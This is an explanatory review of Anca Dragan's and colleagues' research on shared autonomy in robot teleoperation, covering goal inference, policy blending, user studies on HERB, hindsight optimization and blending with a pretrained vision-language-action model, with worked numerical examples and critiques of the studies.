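# Anca Dragan's research on shared autonomy and assistive teleoperation

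## Why a robot that helps its operator must guess what the operator wants

Shared autonomy means that a person and a program control a machine together to achieve the person's goal. It grew out of teleoperation, where a person controls a robot through an interface such as a joystick, a keyboard or a body tracker. Anca Dragan worked on shared autonomy at Carnegie Mellon University with Siddhartha Srinivasa, and later at the University of California, Berkeley, with Siddharth Reddy and Sergey Levine. They wanted a program that could help without anyone telling it the person's goal.

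Even a simple task like picking up a bottle can be hard to teleoperate. Suppose a person standing in front of a body tracker wants a robot to take a bottle off a dining table. When the person reaches out, the tracker reads the arm's pose and software converts it into joint angles for the robot, so the robot reaches out too. In principle, the robot's hand should end up around the bottle. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) uses a similar scene as its running example, in which the operator keeps correcting the motion, stops, starts again, and bumps into the table.

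Dragan and her colleagues attribute the difficulty of teleoperation to its indirectness: the operator drives a machine that does the task. HERB, the Carnegie Mellon robot in their experiments, has two roughly human arms with seven joints each, but their joint limits, link lengths and proportions differ from a person's. A pose that comes naturally to the operator may therefore have no good counterpart on the robot. Someone who reaches for a bottle with their own hand also feels the contact and knows where the hand is without looking. The operator gets no exact equivalent of either sense from the robot's arm.

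Improving the conversion from human pose to robot pose helps somewhat. The da Vinci surgical robot has a clutch that lets a surgeon pause, move back to a comfortable position and carry on, which adds a constant offset to the conversion from then on. Dragan and Srinivasa also let the user pause and give examples of which robot pose should match a particular human pose. Each example changes the conversion for that pose and those near it. But the operator still has to steer the whole reach, and some reaches are hard to steer even with a better conversion.

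*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, published by Dragan and Srinivasa in March 2012, gave the reason for not letting the robot do the grasping alone. The user understands the task in ways the robot does not, such as what to look for in a cupboard, or that a glass of water needs more care than a box of tissues. A robot that acts alone on an incomplete model may skillfully carry out the wrong plan. If there is a box on the table beside the bottle, even a robot with perfect grasping skills cannot determine which of the two to grasp.

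The operator's arm is already moving toward something, and that motion provides evidence about the goal without extra effort from the operator. The operator could instead name the object first, from a menu or by voice, and the robot wouldn't have to guess the object for that grasp. But the menu would have to include the right object, and the operator would have to stop to use it before every movement. Naming the object also doesn't specify how the robot should reach it, which may matter to the operator.

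### Assistance before 2012

Dragan and colleagues start the history with Goertz's 1963 work on teleoperated manipulators for handling radioactive material. Later researchers added software that shaped the operator's motion. Virtual fixtures are constraints on the operator's input. *SoftNash* (2025), a recent paper on the technique, gives the example of snapping the motion onto a desired path. Potential-field methods add a push away from each obstacle and, often, a pull toward the target to the operator's command. Crandall and Goodrich used such a field in 2002 to keep a robot clear of obstacles. In 2005, Kofman and colleagues had the robot take over and finish the grasp once the hand was close enough to the target.

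Other researchers divided the work between user and robot differently. In 2000, Debus and colleagues proposed that the robot control the orientation of a cylinder while the user inserted it into a socket. In 2005, Aarno, Ekvall and Kragic had the robot help more as the probability of the predicted intention rose, up to a maximum.

Most of these methods help only if the robot has the operator's target, or something close to it. A fixture along a path is useful only if the path leads where the operator wants to go, and a robot that completes a grasp near the target must have the right target. Identifying the target hardly matters when there is one object on the table, but it matters a great deal when there are two. A mistake also does more harm when the robot's help is more forceful.

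### Do operators want more help or less?

By 2011, it was still unclear whether people liked being helped. You and Hauser found that users controlling a robot arm with two-dimensional input preferred aggressive assistance, which takes control readily. This agreed with an earlier finding by Marayong and colleagues that more autonomous help was also faster. But that same year, Kim and colleagues found that their users preferred to steer manually even though it was more mentally demanding, which counts against the assumption that operators mainly want less work.

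Dragan and Srinivasa thought the two findings were compatible because the tasks differed in difficulty. Help on an easy task saves little time and makes the operator feel somewhat less in control, but it may save a lot of struggling on a hard one. As evidence, they noted that the gap in completion time between the more and less autonomous modes differed between the two studies.

This reading is reasonable, but it relies on an after-the-fact comparison of other teams' experiments, and studies that differ in difficulty can easily differ in other respects too. Users might also welcome help when the robot has the right object and resent it when the robot has the wrong one. Dragan and colleagues mention Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant, which offered help whatever the situation and irritated a lot of people. How much autonomy users want probably depends on both the task and the accuracy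 of the robot's guess. So the researchers had people operate HERB in a single experiment that varied the difficulty of the task, the correctness of the prediction and the aggressiveness of the help.

### The papers

The two-page paper of March 2012, for a conference on human-robot interaction in Boston, first reported that experiment. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) presented the theory that July at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Sydney. It described assistance as policy blending, a weighted average of the user's input and the robot's predicted action. It treated predicting the user's intent as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour.

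Two journal articles followed in 2013. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*, was the longer treatment and included a control-theoretic analysis of how to combine the two inputs. The article with Kenton Lee, then at the University of Pennsylvania, appeared in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction*. It combined the work on assistance with the work on customizing the interface, and added a study of how well people can make their intentions readable to the robot when its body moves differently from theirs.

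The next paper in this line, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), came from Berkeley five years later. Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained a neural network to help people play a landing game or fly a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. They tried to do without the models of the task and the user that earlier methods had relied on.

Dragan is on leave from her associate professorship at Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to her biography on the lecture site Underline. In September 2026, the DeepMind Institute published an essay by Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah.

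Dragan has talked several times about why machines should infer what people want. In an interview with Craig, Chari and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical Systems*, she recalled that the work on reading people's actions began with what a person is reaching for, and only later expanded to include things like whether the person is confident or hesitant. She explained that goals were the easy case because one can write an equation for a goal and learn fairly easily how people reach for different ones, while there is no obvious equation for confidence.

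A second reason, from the same interview (Conn 2017, *Anca Dragan Interview*), is that people find it hard to specify objectives for robots. They forget corner cases, and a system that gets better at optimizing the stated objective may end up doing something nobody wanted. Dragan's remedy is for the agent to be uncertain about its objective and "treat human input as valuable observations" about the objective the person really has. In the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *What to optimize for*, she traced this idea to her intuition in graduate school that deciding what to optimize was a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it. In a 2023 lecture, reported by Brown in *AI agents that do what we want*, she recalled that the focus during her graduate programme was on robots that could complete tasks, and that people paid little attention to defining the objectives.

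These recollections date from 2017 and after, and they make the early work sound a little more like the later work than it was. The argument in the 2012 papers is narrower. The person knows they want the bottle and could say so, but the interface is clumsy and the robot lacks that information. The later work addresses a different problem, that people fail to write down a complete objective. Both treat human input as evidence of what the person wants rather than as a command to follow exactly.

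### States, actions and goals

The papers share a small technical vocabulary, and the table with the bottle and the box is enough to explain it.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Here, that means the angles of the robot's joints and the positions of the bottle and the box. An *action* is what the robot does in the next instant, such as turning its shoulder and elbow slightly. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "From wherever the arm is now, move along the shortest path to the bottle" is a policy, and so is the same rule with "box" in place of "bottle".

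A *cost* is a number that measures how bad a motion is. In the HERB experiments, the robot's policy minimized the length of the path in configuration space. A point in that space is one complete setting of the arm's joints, so a short path means little joint movement overall, though the hand may not move in the straightest line. A *reward* is a cost with the sign reversed, so better outcomes get higher numbers. The robot might receive 1 when its hand closes on the right object and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for hitting the table. The program in the 2018 paper tries to maximize the expected total reward over the rest of the task, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

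The *goal* is the outcome the user wants, in this case to grasp the bottle rather than the box. It determines which motions are good. Even a short, smooth reach to the box wastes time if the user wants the bottle.

Reddy and colleagues describe the formulation that earlier researchers had used to combine these pieces. The full state is a pair (s, g), where s is the physical situation and g is the user's goal. The robot's actions change s, while g stays fixed during the task. The robot observes s and the user's input, but never g. The probability of each input, given s and g, is the user's policy, which describes how this person tends to move when, for example, the arm is in a certain position and they want the bottle. This is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that part of the state, here the goal, is hidden, and "Markov" refers to the assumption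 that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

In this formulation, the reward depends on g, so the robot generally cannot determine which action is best without estimating g. If the bottle and the box are in nearly the same direction, the first part of the reach is the same for both, and the robot can safely help with it without an estimate. After the two paths diverge, pushing toward one object also means pushing away from the other.

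The robot has to estimate the user's goal from their inputs while the motion is still under way. Because the estimate can be wrong, the robot also needs a rule for how much of its action should come from the user and how much from the prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa call this arbitration, and their article with Lee describes it as a far subtler challenge than prediction.

Both steps require knowledge that may not be available. According to Reddy and colleagues, earlier methods tended to assume a model of how the machine responds to commands, a set of possible goals, and a model of how the user behaves when pursuing each goal. A builder can supply all three, at least roughly, when the task involves two objects on a table. But someone landing a quadrotor may be choosing a spot with a later task in mind, on ground that no one has divided into candidate sites, and may be flying badly because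 the controls are unfamiliar. In that case, the program has to learn from experience how to help, without being given those models.

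## Inferring the user's goal from their inputs

When there are a few objects on a table, the robot can list what the user might be reaching for, but that list changes from one meal to the next. Several earlier systems learned a fixed set of motions in training and used a classifier to decide which one the user's input most resembled, which works only while the goals and the paths to them stay the same. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, an extended abstract on interactive learning, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) have the robot find the candidate goals at run time. It then picks the goal with the highest posterior probability, meaning the most probable goal given the user's inputs so far. The calculation could also include other cues, such as gaze.

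The crudest way to infer the user's goal is to pick the object closest to their hand. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) calls this "amnesic prediction" because it ignores how the hand got there. The rule needs no model of the user, and it is right late in a reach, when the hand is beside its target. It fails when someone reaches past one object to get another.

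Dragan and Srinivasa used this rule in their HERB experiment because they could easily make it predict the wrong goal. They always asked users to grasp the farther of two objects, so the robot headed for the wrong one until the user's pose came closer to the right one. In the trials where they wanted a correct prediction, they told the robot the goal. The experiment therefore does not test how well a robot can infer goals.

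### From paths to probabilities

A better guess takes account of where the hand is going. Dragan and Srinivasa borrow the assumption from inverse reinforcement learning that the user is roughly minimizing some cost. They model the probability of a path to a given goal as proportional to exp(−C), where C is the path's cost, so a path whose cost is one unit higher than another's is about 37% as likely.

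Dragan derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. If we know only the average cost of the paths that people take, the exponential is the probability distribution that matches this average while assuming the least else. Her derivation is for the reverse problem, in which a person watches a robot and guesses its goal, but she applies the same algorithm to a robot that watches a teleoperator.

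Bayes' rule then requires the probability of the motion so far, given each goal. This is the sum of exp(−C) over every path that begins with this motion and ends at the goal, divided by the same sum over every path from the start to the goal. In 2009 Ziebart and colleagues computed this probability for pedestrians using soft-maximum value iteration, which computes a value for every state. A grid with 50 steps per dimension has 2,500 states for a pedestrian's two position coordinates, but about 780 billion for the seven joints of HERB's arm.

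The way around this is Laplace's method, which replaces each sum with an estimate based on the best path alone. Near the best path, a quadratic function approximates the cost, so the weights exp(−C) form a bell curve. The area under the curve depends on its height, which the cost of the best path determines, and on its width. If the cost is quadratic to begin with, the width is the same for every goal and drops out of the comparison. That leaves

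P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp[C\*(S→G) − C(S→U) − C\*(U→G)]

Here S is the start, U is the user's current position, C(S→U) is the cost of the path the user took, and C\* is the cost of the best path between two points. P(G) is the prior probability of the goal, before any motion. Dragan gives every goal the same prior, though the context of the task could supply a better one. The bracket compares the best path from S to G with the path through U, optimistically assuming that the user makes no further detours. If the path through U has a much higher cost, G probably isn't the goal.

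Dragan and Srinivasa use the sum of squared velocities along the path as the cost, which makes a straight line at constant speed the best motion. They report that even this simple cost works well in practice. They show one reach to a box with the correct and incorrect predictions marked along it, but a single reach isn't enough to establish how often the method is right.

There is better evidence that the formula resembles the way people read motion. In an online experiment, Dragan showed people a video of a dot, HERB or a human actor reaching for one of two objects, and asked them to stop the video once they knew which object it was. On a score that rewards early correct guesses, they averaged 6.75 on the paths the formula rated as clearer and 5.73 on the others, against 2.5 for random guessing. This is encouraging, but people watching a carefully designed reach have an easier job than a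 robot watching someone struggle with an interface.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. The cost is path length, which isn't quadratic, so the formula is only approximate here. The hand starts at S = (0, 0), a near object N is at (0, 3), and the object the user wants, F, is at (3, 5). At the start, both objects are equally likely to be the goal. The user has moved in a straight line towards F and reached (1.2, 2).

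| | Near object N | Wanted object F |
|---|---|---|
| Best path from the start | 3.00 | 5.83 |
| Path so far | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Best path from here | 1.56 | 3.50 |
| Excess cost | 0.89 | 0 |
| exp(−excess cost) | 0.41 | 1 |
| Probability | 29% | 71% |

The nearest-object rule picks N, which is less than half as far away as F. It would keep picking N until the hand had covered about two thirds of the distance to F, by which point the path formula would give F a probability of about 94%.

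The 71% depends on the scale of the cost, so it should not be taken too literally. If we measured the same distances in units half as long, every cost would double and the probability of F would rise to 86% for the same user input. The scale is an assumption about how closely people follow the best path. With equal priors, it doesn't change which object is most probable, but it does change the robot's confidence, which can determine how strongly the robot helps.

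The path so far is also the same in both columns, so it cancels out. When one cost function applies to every goal, only the start and current position matter, so the result would still be 71% if the user had wandered before reaching (1.2, 2). Dragan's derivation allows a separate cost function for each goal, in which case the route would matter too.

### Users who steer differently

Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that their users steered in different ways. Some took direct paths, while others made progress in one dimension at a time. Some went over obstacles and others went around them.

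This can make the formula favor the wrong object. Suppose the user in the example wants F but prefers to move up first and then sideways. At (0, 2) the hand is on the straight line to N, and the formula gives N about 60%. Using vertical plus horizontal distance instead of path length suits this user better. The two objects then come out equal at (0, 2), which is right because someone who moves this way would pass through that point on the way to either. One step to the right, at (1, 2), F gets 88%.

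For future work, Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the robot learn each user's cost function, written as a weighted combination of features of the path. The robot would update the weights after each example of a reach to a goal, using an existing method that solves a convex optimization problem. They noted that if the robot helps aggressively and has the wrong goal, the user fights it, and the resulting path is a poor example of how that user normally moves. But if the robot holds back to get clean examples, it won't help enough on hard tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that the robot could take into account how hard the task is likely to be and how good its recent predictions have been, and could discard examples where the prediction failed.

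No single cost function is likely to suit everyone. When Dragan asked five people how they expected the robot HERB to reach for an object, they described five different motions, including one in which it moved one joint at a time. She asked what they expected of the robot, not how they would teleoperate it, but operators may well steer the arm the way they expect it to move.

A better cost function also doesn't help when the user's goal is missing from the list, because the probabilities always add up to one over the objects the robot has found. If the user is reaching for a saltcellar that the robot failed to detect, the formula still divides the full 100% between the bottle and the box. Dragan found a related problem with human observers. When a robot exaggerated its motion too much, they started to suspect that it had some other goal entirely, an option the formula lacks unless someone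 adds it.

### The robot's own motion as evidence

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, identified another problem. The shortcut that uses only the start and present positions assumes that the user's inputs produced the motion in between, but the robot produces some of that motion once it starts helping.

Suppose there are the same two objects, but the user hasn't touched the joystick yet. The robot starts with a slightly higher probability for N, so it moves the hand up to (0, 2). If it then applies the path formula, it counts its own motion as evidence for N. With equal priors, that motion would raise the probability of N from 50% to 60%. The increase gives the robot more reason to move towards N, and moving there raises the probability again, without any input from the user.

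How bad this is depends partly on the interface. HERB's body tracker records what the user did separately from where the robot went, while a joystick gives only a series of pushes, which are tempting to summarize using the robot's position.

Javdani and colleagues count only the pushes. For each moment t, they calculate how probable the user's input u was, given the robot's state x and a possible goal g. They multiply these probabilities together,

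p(inputs | g) = ∏ p(uₜ | xₜ, g)

and apply Bayes' rule to the result. The robot's help still changes the state in which the user gives the next input, but the movement itself no longer counts as evidence. In their demonstration, the robot moved without any user input and the goal probabilities stayed the same. They changed when the user pushed forward, and again when the user pushed left.

This approach requires a model of what the user would do in every state the robot might pass through, whereas the shortcut needed only the costs of a few best paths. The model also assumes that people act as if they don't know the robot is helping, but in practice they notice. Dragan and colleagues point out that when the robot is clearly doing the right thing, the user has less reason to provide good input. The user's input may therefore become worse evidence as the assistance gets stronger, even if the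 robot infers the goal only from what the user does. The researchers conclude that the predictor has to adapt to how much the robot is helping.

### Training users to be easier to predict

Users can also help the robot avoid mistakes by making their intentions obvious, and they have a reason to, because a robot that infers the wrong goal gets in their way. In the worked example, a user who swung out to the right, to (1.8, 1.5), would have moved about as far from the start as before, but the probability of F would have been 81% instead of 71%. The detour would have made the whole reach only about 4% longer.

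Dragan and colleagues tested whether people could learn to do this. Four students new to the system teleoperated HERB towards one of two objects in the same six scenarios before and after training. The training began on a two-dimensional display, where the students built a path by placing points between the start and the goal. After each point, they saw which goal the robot would predict and with what probability. All four learned to exaggerate to the left or right. They then practised on the real robot with the same kind of feedback, which the researchers switched off for the final test.

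The researchers scored each reach by averaging the quality of the predictions along it. A score of 1 means a confident correct prediction, −1 a confident wrong one, and 0 an even split. The average rose from 0.19 before training to 0.27 afterwards. The increase was statistically significant (p = .002), but training accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. Dragan and colleagues warn that the robot might not be able to turn such a small improvement into better help.

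The researchers suspected that the exaggerated motions were hard to produce because HERB isn't built like a person, so four new users repeated the study with a simulated robot whose proportions and joints matched their own. The average rose from 0.21 to 0.42, and training accounted for nearly 10% of the variation. The improvement was significantly larger than on HERB (p = .027).

With four people in each group, the study shows that some users can learn to make their goals clearer. It can't tell us how much a typical user would gain, or how many would gain nothing. The tests use 24 before-and-after pairs per group, but six of those pairs come from each person, and 24 reaches by four people say less about the public than 24 reaches by 24 people. There was also no group that practised without the training. Dragan and colleagues reply that the users' hands moved out to the side after training,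 just as they had learned to do on the flat display, which looks more like a deliberate change than the effect of practice. Practice could still have contributed, though.­

The comparison between the two robots is weaker because the groups had different people, and one group used a real robot while the other used a simulation, which may be easier to control. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that they don't know whether users need the training. It might be enough to tell people that the robot is trying to guess their goal.

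### From a goal to a movement

After picking a goal, the robot must work out its next action towards it. The usual planners for an arm with many joints search randomly for a collision-free path and then shorten it, so they find a different path each time. When Dragan and Srinivasa ran such a planner 20 times on the same reach, the arm was in a different place at the same moment in each run.

When a robot arm works alone, it hardly matters whether it reaches for an object the same way each time. But an operator who shares control of the arm has to judge from its motion whether it is going to the right object, and that is hard if the path keeps changing. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use trajectory optimization, which starts with a simple path and bends it smoothly away from obstacles, so that similar tasks produce similar motions. The optimizer can get stuck on a bad path. They reduce this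 problem by letting it choose among several acceptable ways to finish the grasp, and by using past experience to give it a better starting path.

Even an efficient, repeatable motion may not reveal the goal early if two objects are in nearly the same direction. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that the robot could ask users to guess its goal as it moved and adjust its motion until they guessed correctly.

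## Deciding how much control the robot takes

Once the robot has predicted a goal and planned a path to it, there are two candidates for its next action: the user's input U and the predicted action P. In policy blending, Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot execute a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α)U + αP

The blending weight α sets how much control the robot has. When α is 0, the user teleoperates the robot without assistance. When α is 1, the user's input has no direct effect on the motion, though it can still change the robot's prediction of the user's goal.

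Suppose the user pushes the hand 10 cm to the right, so U = (10, 0), while the path to the predicted object runs up and to the right, with P = (6, 8). If α = 0.4, the hand moves

0.6 · (10, 0) + 0.4 · (6, 8) = (8.4, 3.2)

which is mostly where the user pushed, with some lift towards the object. If α = 1, it moves (6, 8). Both U and P are 10 cm long, but the blended step is only 9 cm long because they point in different directions. The more they diverge, the more length the average loses. At α = 0.5, two equal and opposite actions cancel out and the hand stops.

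The robot recalculates P and α at every time step, so its share of control can change during a reach. This lets Dragan and Srinivasa describe earlier systems as different choices of α. In Kofman's system, α jumped from 0 to 1 near the target, and in Aarno's it rose gradually to a maximum below 1. In Debus's, α was always 1 but applied only to the cylinder's orientation. Potential fields keep α below 1 throughout. The user could also set α with a switch.

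The formula makes these systems easier to compare, but it doesn't determine which α to use. If α can depend on anything, a great many systems will fit. Dragan and Srinivasa add a more substantive principle, that α should depend on how good the prediction is.

### Confidence, and two ways to act on it

For HERB, they measured the robot's confidence in its prediction as

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm pose to the predicted target, and D is the distance beyond which the confidence c is zero. If D were 50 cm, c would be 0.6 at 20 cm from the target and 0.9 at 5 cm.

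They then compared two rules for turning c into α. Under the timid rule, α rises with c but levels off below 1, so the user always keeps some control. Under the aggressive rule, the robot takes control as soon as c passes a threshold. In the example above, the timid rule might give α = 0.4 and the aggressive rule α = 1.

This measure is crude because it depends on how close the hand is to an object, not on how likely the prediction is to be right. If the hand passes close to the wrong object on its way to the right one, confidence peaks near the wrong object. An alternative, which Javdani and colleagues use to illustrate their own method, is the gap between the highest and lowest goal probabilities. For two objects at 71% and 29%, the gap is 0.42 wherever the hand is.

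### The HERB experiment

Eight students, aged 18 to 28 and new to the system, teleoperated HERB to grasp one of two objects. The object was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed. The robot's prediction was either right or wrong, and its help was either timid or aggressive. Every student did all eight combinations once, a within-subjects design that compares each person with themselves. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and modes, and had everyone first do three pickups without assistance to reduce the effect of practice and measure initial skill.

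A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds compared with right ones, hard tasks added 22.9 seconds compared with easy ones, and the aggressive mode added 19.4 seconds compared with the timid one. All three differences were statistically significant. But the robot was wrong in half of the trials by design, and aggressive help did much more harm in those trials, so the 19.4 seconds don't show that timid help is better in general. The results by type of task are more informative:

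| Task | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, prediction right | About the same | Evenly split |
| Hard, prediction right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Easy, prediction wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, prediction wrong | Timid | Timid |

The interaction between aggressiveness and correctness was significant, but the three-way interaction with difficulty was not (p = .11). Dragan and Srinivasa call it marginally significant, though their threshold was .05, and expect that more users would strengthen it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the best mode depends on whether the robot's prediction is right, and weaker evidence that this dependence changes with difficulty. Still, all eight students were faster with aggressive help on the hard tasks when the prediction was right. If the two modes were equally fast, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

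Students largely preferred whichever mode was faster, with a correlation of .66 between preference and time, but there were exceptions. On hard tasks, some strongly preferred the aggressive mode even though it had saved them little time, because they appreciated its precision. On easy tasks, some preferred the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot go wrong, students said they didn't trust the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. But Dragan and colleagues also describe users who followed the robot's motion without realizing it had taken over, and who thought it matched their own very well.

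Dragan and colleagues conclude that arbitration must depend on context. The robot should do less when it is unsure of its prediction and more when the task is hard for the user, and it should adapt to people who like to be in control. This fits the earlier studies, which had disagreed about how much help people want. But the study involved only eight students and two objects, so its conclusions are more a set of sensible design principles than a rule for setting α.

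### How often the robot can afford to be wrong

Dragan and colleagues estimate that aggressive help is faster overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. To see what this means, let g be the time that aggressive help saves when the prediction is right, l the time it loses when the prediction is wrong, and p the probability of a wrong prediction. Aggressive help saves time on average if

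(1 − p)g > pl, or p < g/(g + l)

With a break-even point of 0.16, l/g is 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3. One error therefore costs about as much time as five successes save.

The published averages also let us estimate g and l in seconds. With half the predictions wrong, aggressive help lost 19.4 seconds per trial, so (l − g)/2 = 19.4. Combined with the ratio above, this means aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right (g) and lost about 48 seconds when it was wrong (l). By the same arithmetic, a wrong prediction added only about 2 seconds in the timid mode, where the user could easily override it. These estimates are rough because the 16% is rounded and the statistical model also adjusts for skill and practice.

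A robot has to be quite confident in its prediction to meet this standard. In the earlier example with a near and a far object, the path formula gave the right object a probability of 71% when the user was partway there. If that probability were accurate, a robot taking over then would choose the wrong object 29% of the time, which is well above the break-even point.

The 16% is also an average over easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks aggressive help saved almost no time, so almost any risk of error was too much, while on hard tasks the robot could be wrong more often and still save time. The time lost to an error also depends on the experiment, since a robot that gave up on the wrong object sooner than HERB did would lose less.

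### When the average is worse than either action

Even if the robot has the right goal, it may plan a different path from the user's. Trautman proved in 2015 that linear blending is suboptimal when there are several good paths. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, the user steers left around it with U = (−1, 1), and the robot plans to go right with P = (1, 1). Either path is fine, but with α = 0.5 the robot executes (0, 1) and drives into the obstacle. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) attribute the problem to combining two independent decisions without evaluating the resulting action.

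This is a problem for timid help in particular. The robot avoids the obstacle if it takes over completely and goes right, or if it yields completely and goes left. The intermediate values of α that protected the students from wrong predictions risk a collision here.

The robot may avoid this problem by replanning at every step. If the hand drifts a little to the left, the left-hand path becomes shorter, and the robot may switch to it before anything goes wrong. That depends on the planner and on how much room there is. A more deliberate solution is to change α when the choice comes up. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train an arbitration rule that gives the user more control at decision points, such as two ways around an obstacle or two candidate goals. The rule keeps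 the weighted average but moves it close to the user's action when averaging would be risky.

Trautman's paper shows that blending can fail in this way, but it has no experiments to show how often. The problem may rarely arise when a robot reaches across an uncluttered table.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Policy blending has another weakness, which is that a robot that waits until it is confident about one goal may spend most of the task waiting. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's method, hindsight optimization, lets the robot help with all the likely goals at once. It looks for the action a that minimizes

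Σ p(g) · Q(x, u, a, g)

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Q is the expected cost of finishing the task if the robot is in state x, the user's input is u, the robot does a now, and the goal turns out to be g. The calculation assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user keeps providing input anyway, and they think that a robot that kept testing the user would be frustrating.

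For example, suppose the hand is at (0, 0) and the objects at (0, 3) and (3, 5) are equally likely to be the goal. If the cost is proportional to the remaining distance, the best direction is the average of the directions to the two objects, which is about (0.26, 0.93). Moving this way brings the hand closer to both objects, so the robot can start at nearly full speed without knowing which one the user wants. If the objects were on opposite sides of the hand, the two directions would cancel and the robot would wait for the user.

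Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with policy blending in a study of 10 people who had experience in robotics but hadn't used the system. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = .006) and moved the joysticks less (p = .021).

Even so, participants tended to prefer blending. Their average rating was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), though this wasn't significantly different from the neutral 4. They did feel significantly more in control with blending. One participant reported being a little faster with hindsight optimization but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". People who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often steered against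 the robot.

The 2017 article repeats these results and adds a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. Of the 23 people recruited, 22 completed the task. They again finished faster with hindsight optimization than with blending, and this time they also ranked it higher (p = .006). Blending was no faster than unassisted teleoperation, because it helped only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to start. By then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down.

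The change in preference between the two tasks fits the HERB result that people accept more help when the task is hard. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to blending, because Javdani and colleagues used the distance-based confidence measure from the HERB study for it, and that measure stays at zero far from the target however clear the user's intention is. With a probability-based measure, the robot might have started helping sooner, although three bites on one plate are hard to tell apart from a distance with any measure.

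The fully autonomous mode was the fastest, but it chose the bite for the user, and one user complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Users tended to rank it below unassisted teleoperation, though the difference wasn't significant.

### Blending with a pretrained model

In the HERB study, P came from a motion planner heading for an object on a list. It can now come from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined a pretrained model of this kind, π0.5, with a human operator. The model has full control whenever the operator's hands are off the controls. When the operator gives an input, the three versions of the system do different things:

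- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- Takeover sets α to 0, so the operator has full control.
- Agreement-weighted blending sets α according to the angle θ between the two actions, as 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)).

For the U and P at the start of this section, cos θ is 0.6, so the last rule gives α = 0.97 and the arm mostly follows the model. If the operator pushes directly against the model, α falls to about 0.002. The rule depends on whether the operator agrees with the model, not on the model's confidence, so a model that is wrong but has high confidence still loses control as soon as the operator opposes it.

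Zhou and colleagues tested these rules on ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the objects or goals in tasks the model has learned. They then ran a study in which 14 people did two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also did two tasks with a real arm. The table gives the success rates and, for the ten-task test, the share of time the operator was steering.

| | Ten tasks, one operator | Time steering | Two simulated tasks, 14 people | Two real tasks, 13 people |
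|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 11.7% | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Agreement-weighted | 97.4% | 30.0% | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Teleoperation | 98.8% | 100% | 44.0% | 34.5% |

In the ten-task test, sharing control didn't make success more likely than teleoperation, but it was faster on average and took much less steering. One operator, who had never controlled a robot before, did all of these trials. That person used a keyboard for equal blending and takeover but a gamepad for the agreement-weighted version, so that version's lead of four or five points could be partly due to the controller. The reported figure of 25 trials per task is also odd, because the results include success rates such as 34% and 90%, which 25 trials that each succeed or fail can't produce.

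Equal blending and takeover differ only while the operator is steering, which was about 11% of the time. The model was in full control the rest of the time under both rules, so their near tie doesn't establish that it doesn't matter how the two actions are combined. It supports the more modest conclusion that most of the benefit came from letting the operator step in at the right moments, and that averaging the two actions added little.

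In the larger study, people steered for more of the time and the tie disappeared. In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation, while takeover succeeded in 65.5% of trials. Zhou and colleagues point out that one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's. At α = 0.5, the robot doesn't move if the operator and the model push at full speed in opposite directions. In simulation, people also found equal blending about as tiring as teleoperation, whereas the other two rules reduced their workload.

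On the real arm, all three rules beat teleoperation, and takeover had the highest success rate. Six of the 13 people liked takeover best, four chose equal blending, three chose agreement-weighted blending and none chose teleoperation. Successful trials took 34 to 38 seconds with shared control and 42 seconds without. Teleoperation did much worse here than in the ten-task test, but these people had only three minutes to practise before each new environment, watched through a webcam, and had a time limit of 50 seconds. The model could help them more than it could help an operator who already succeeded almost every time.

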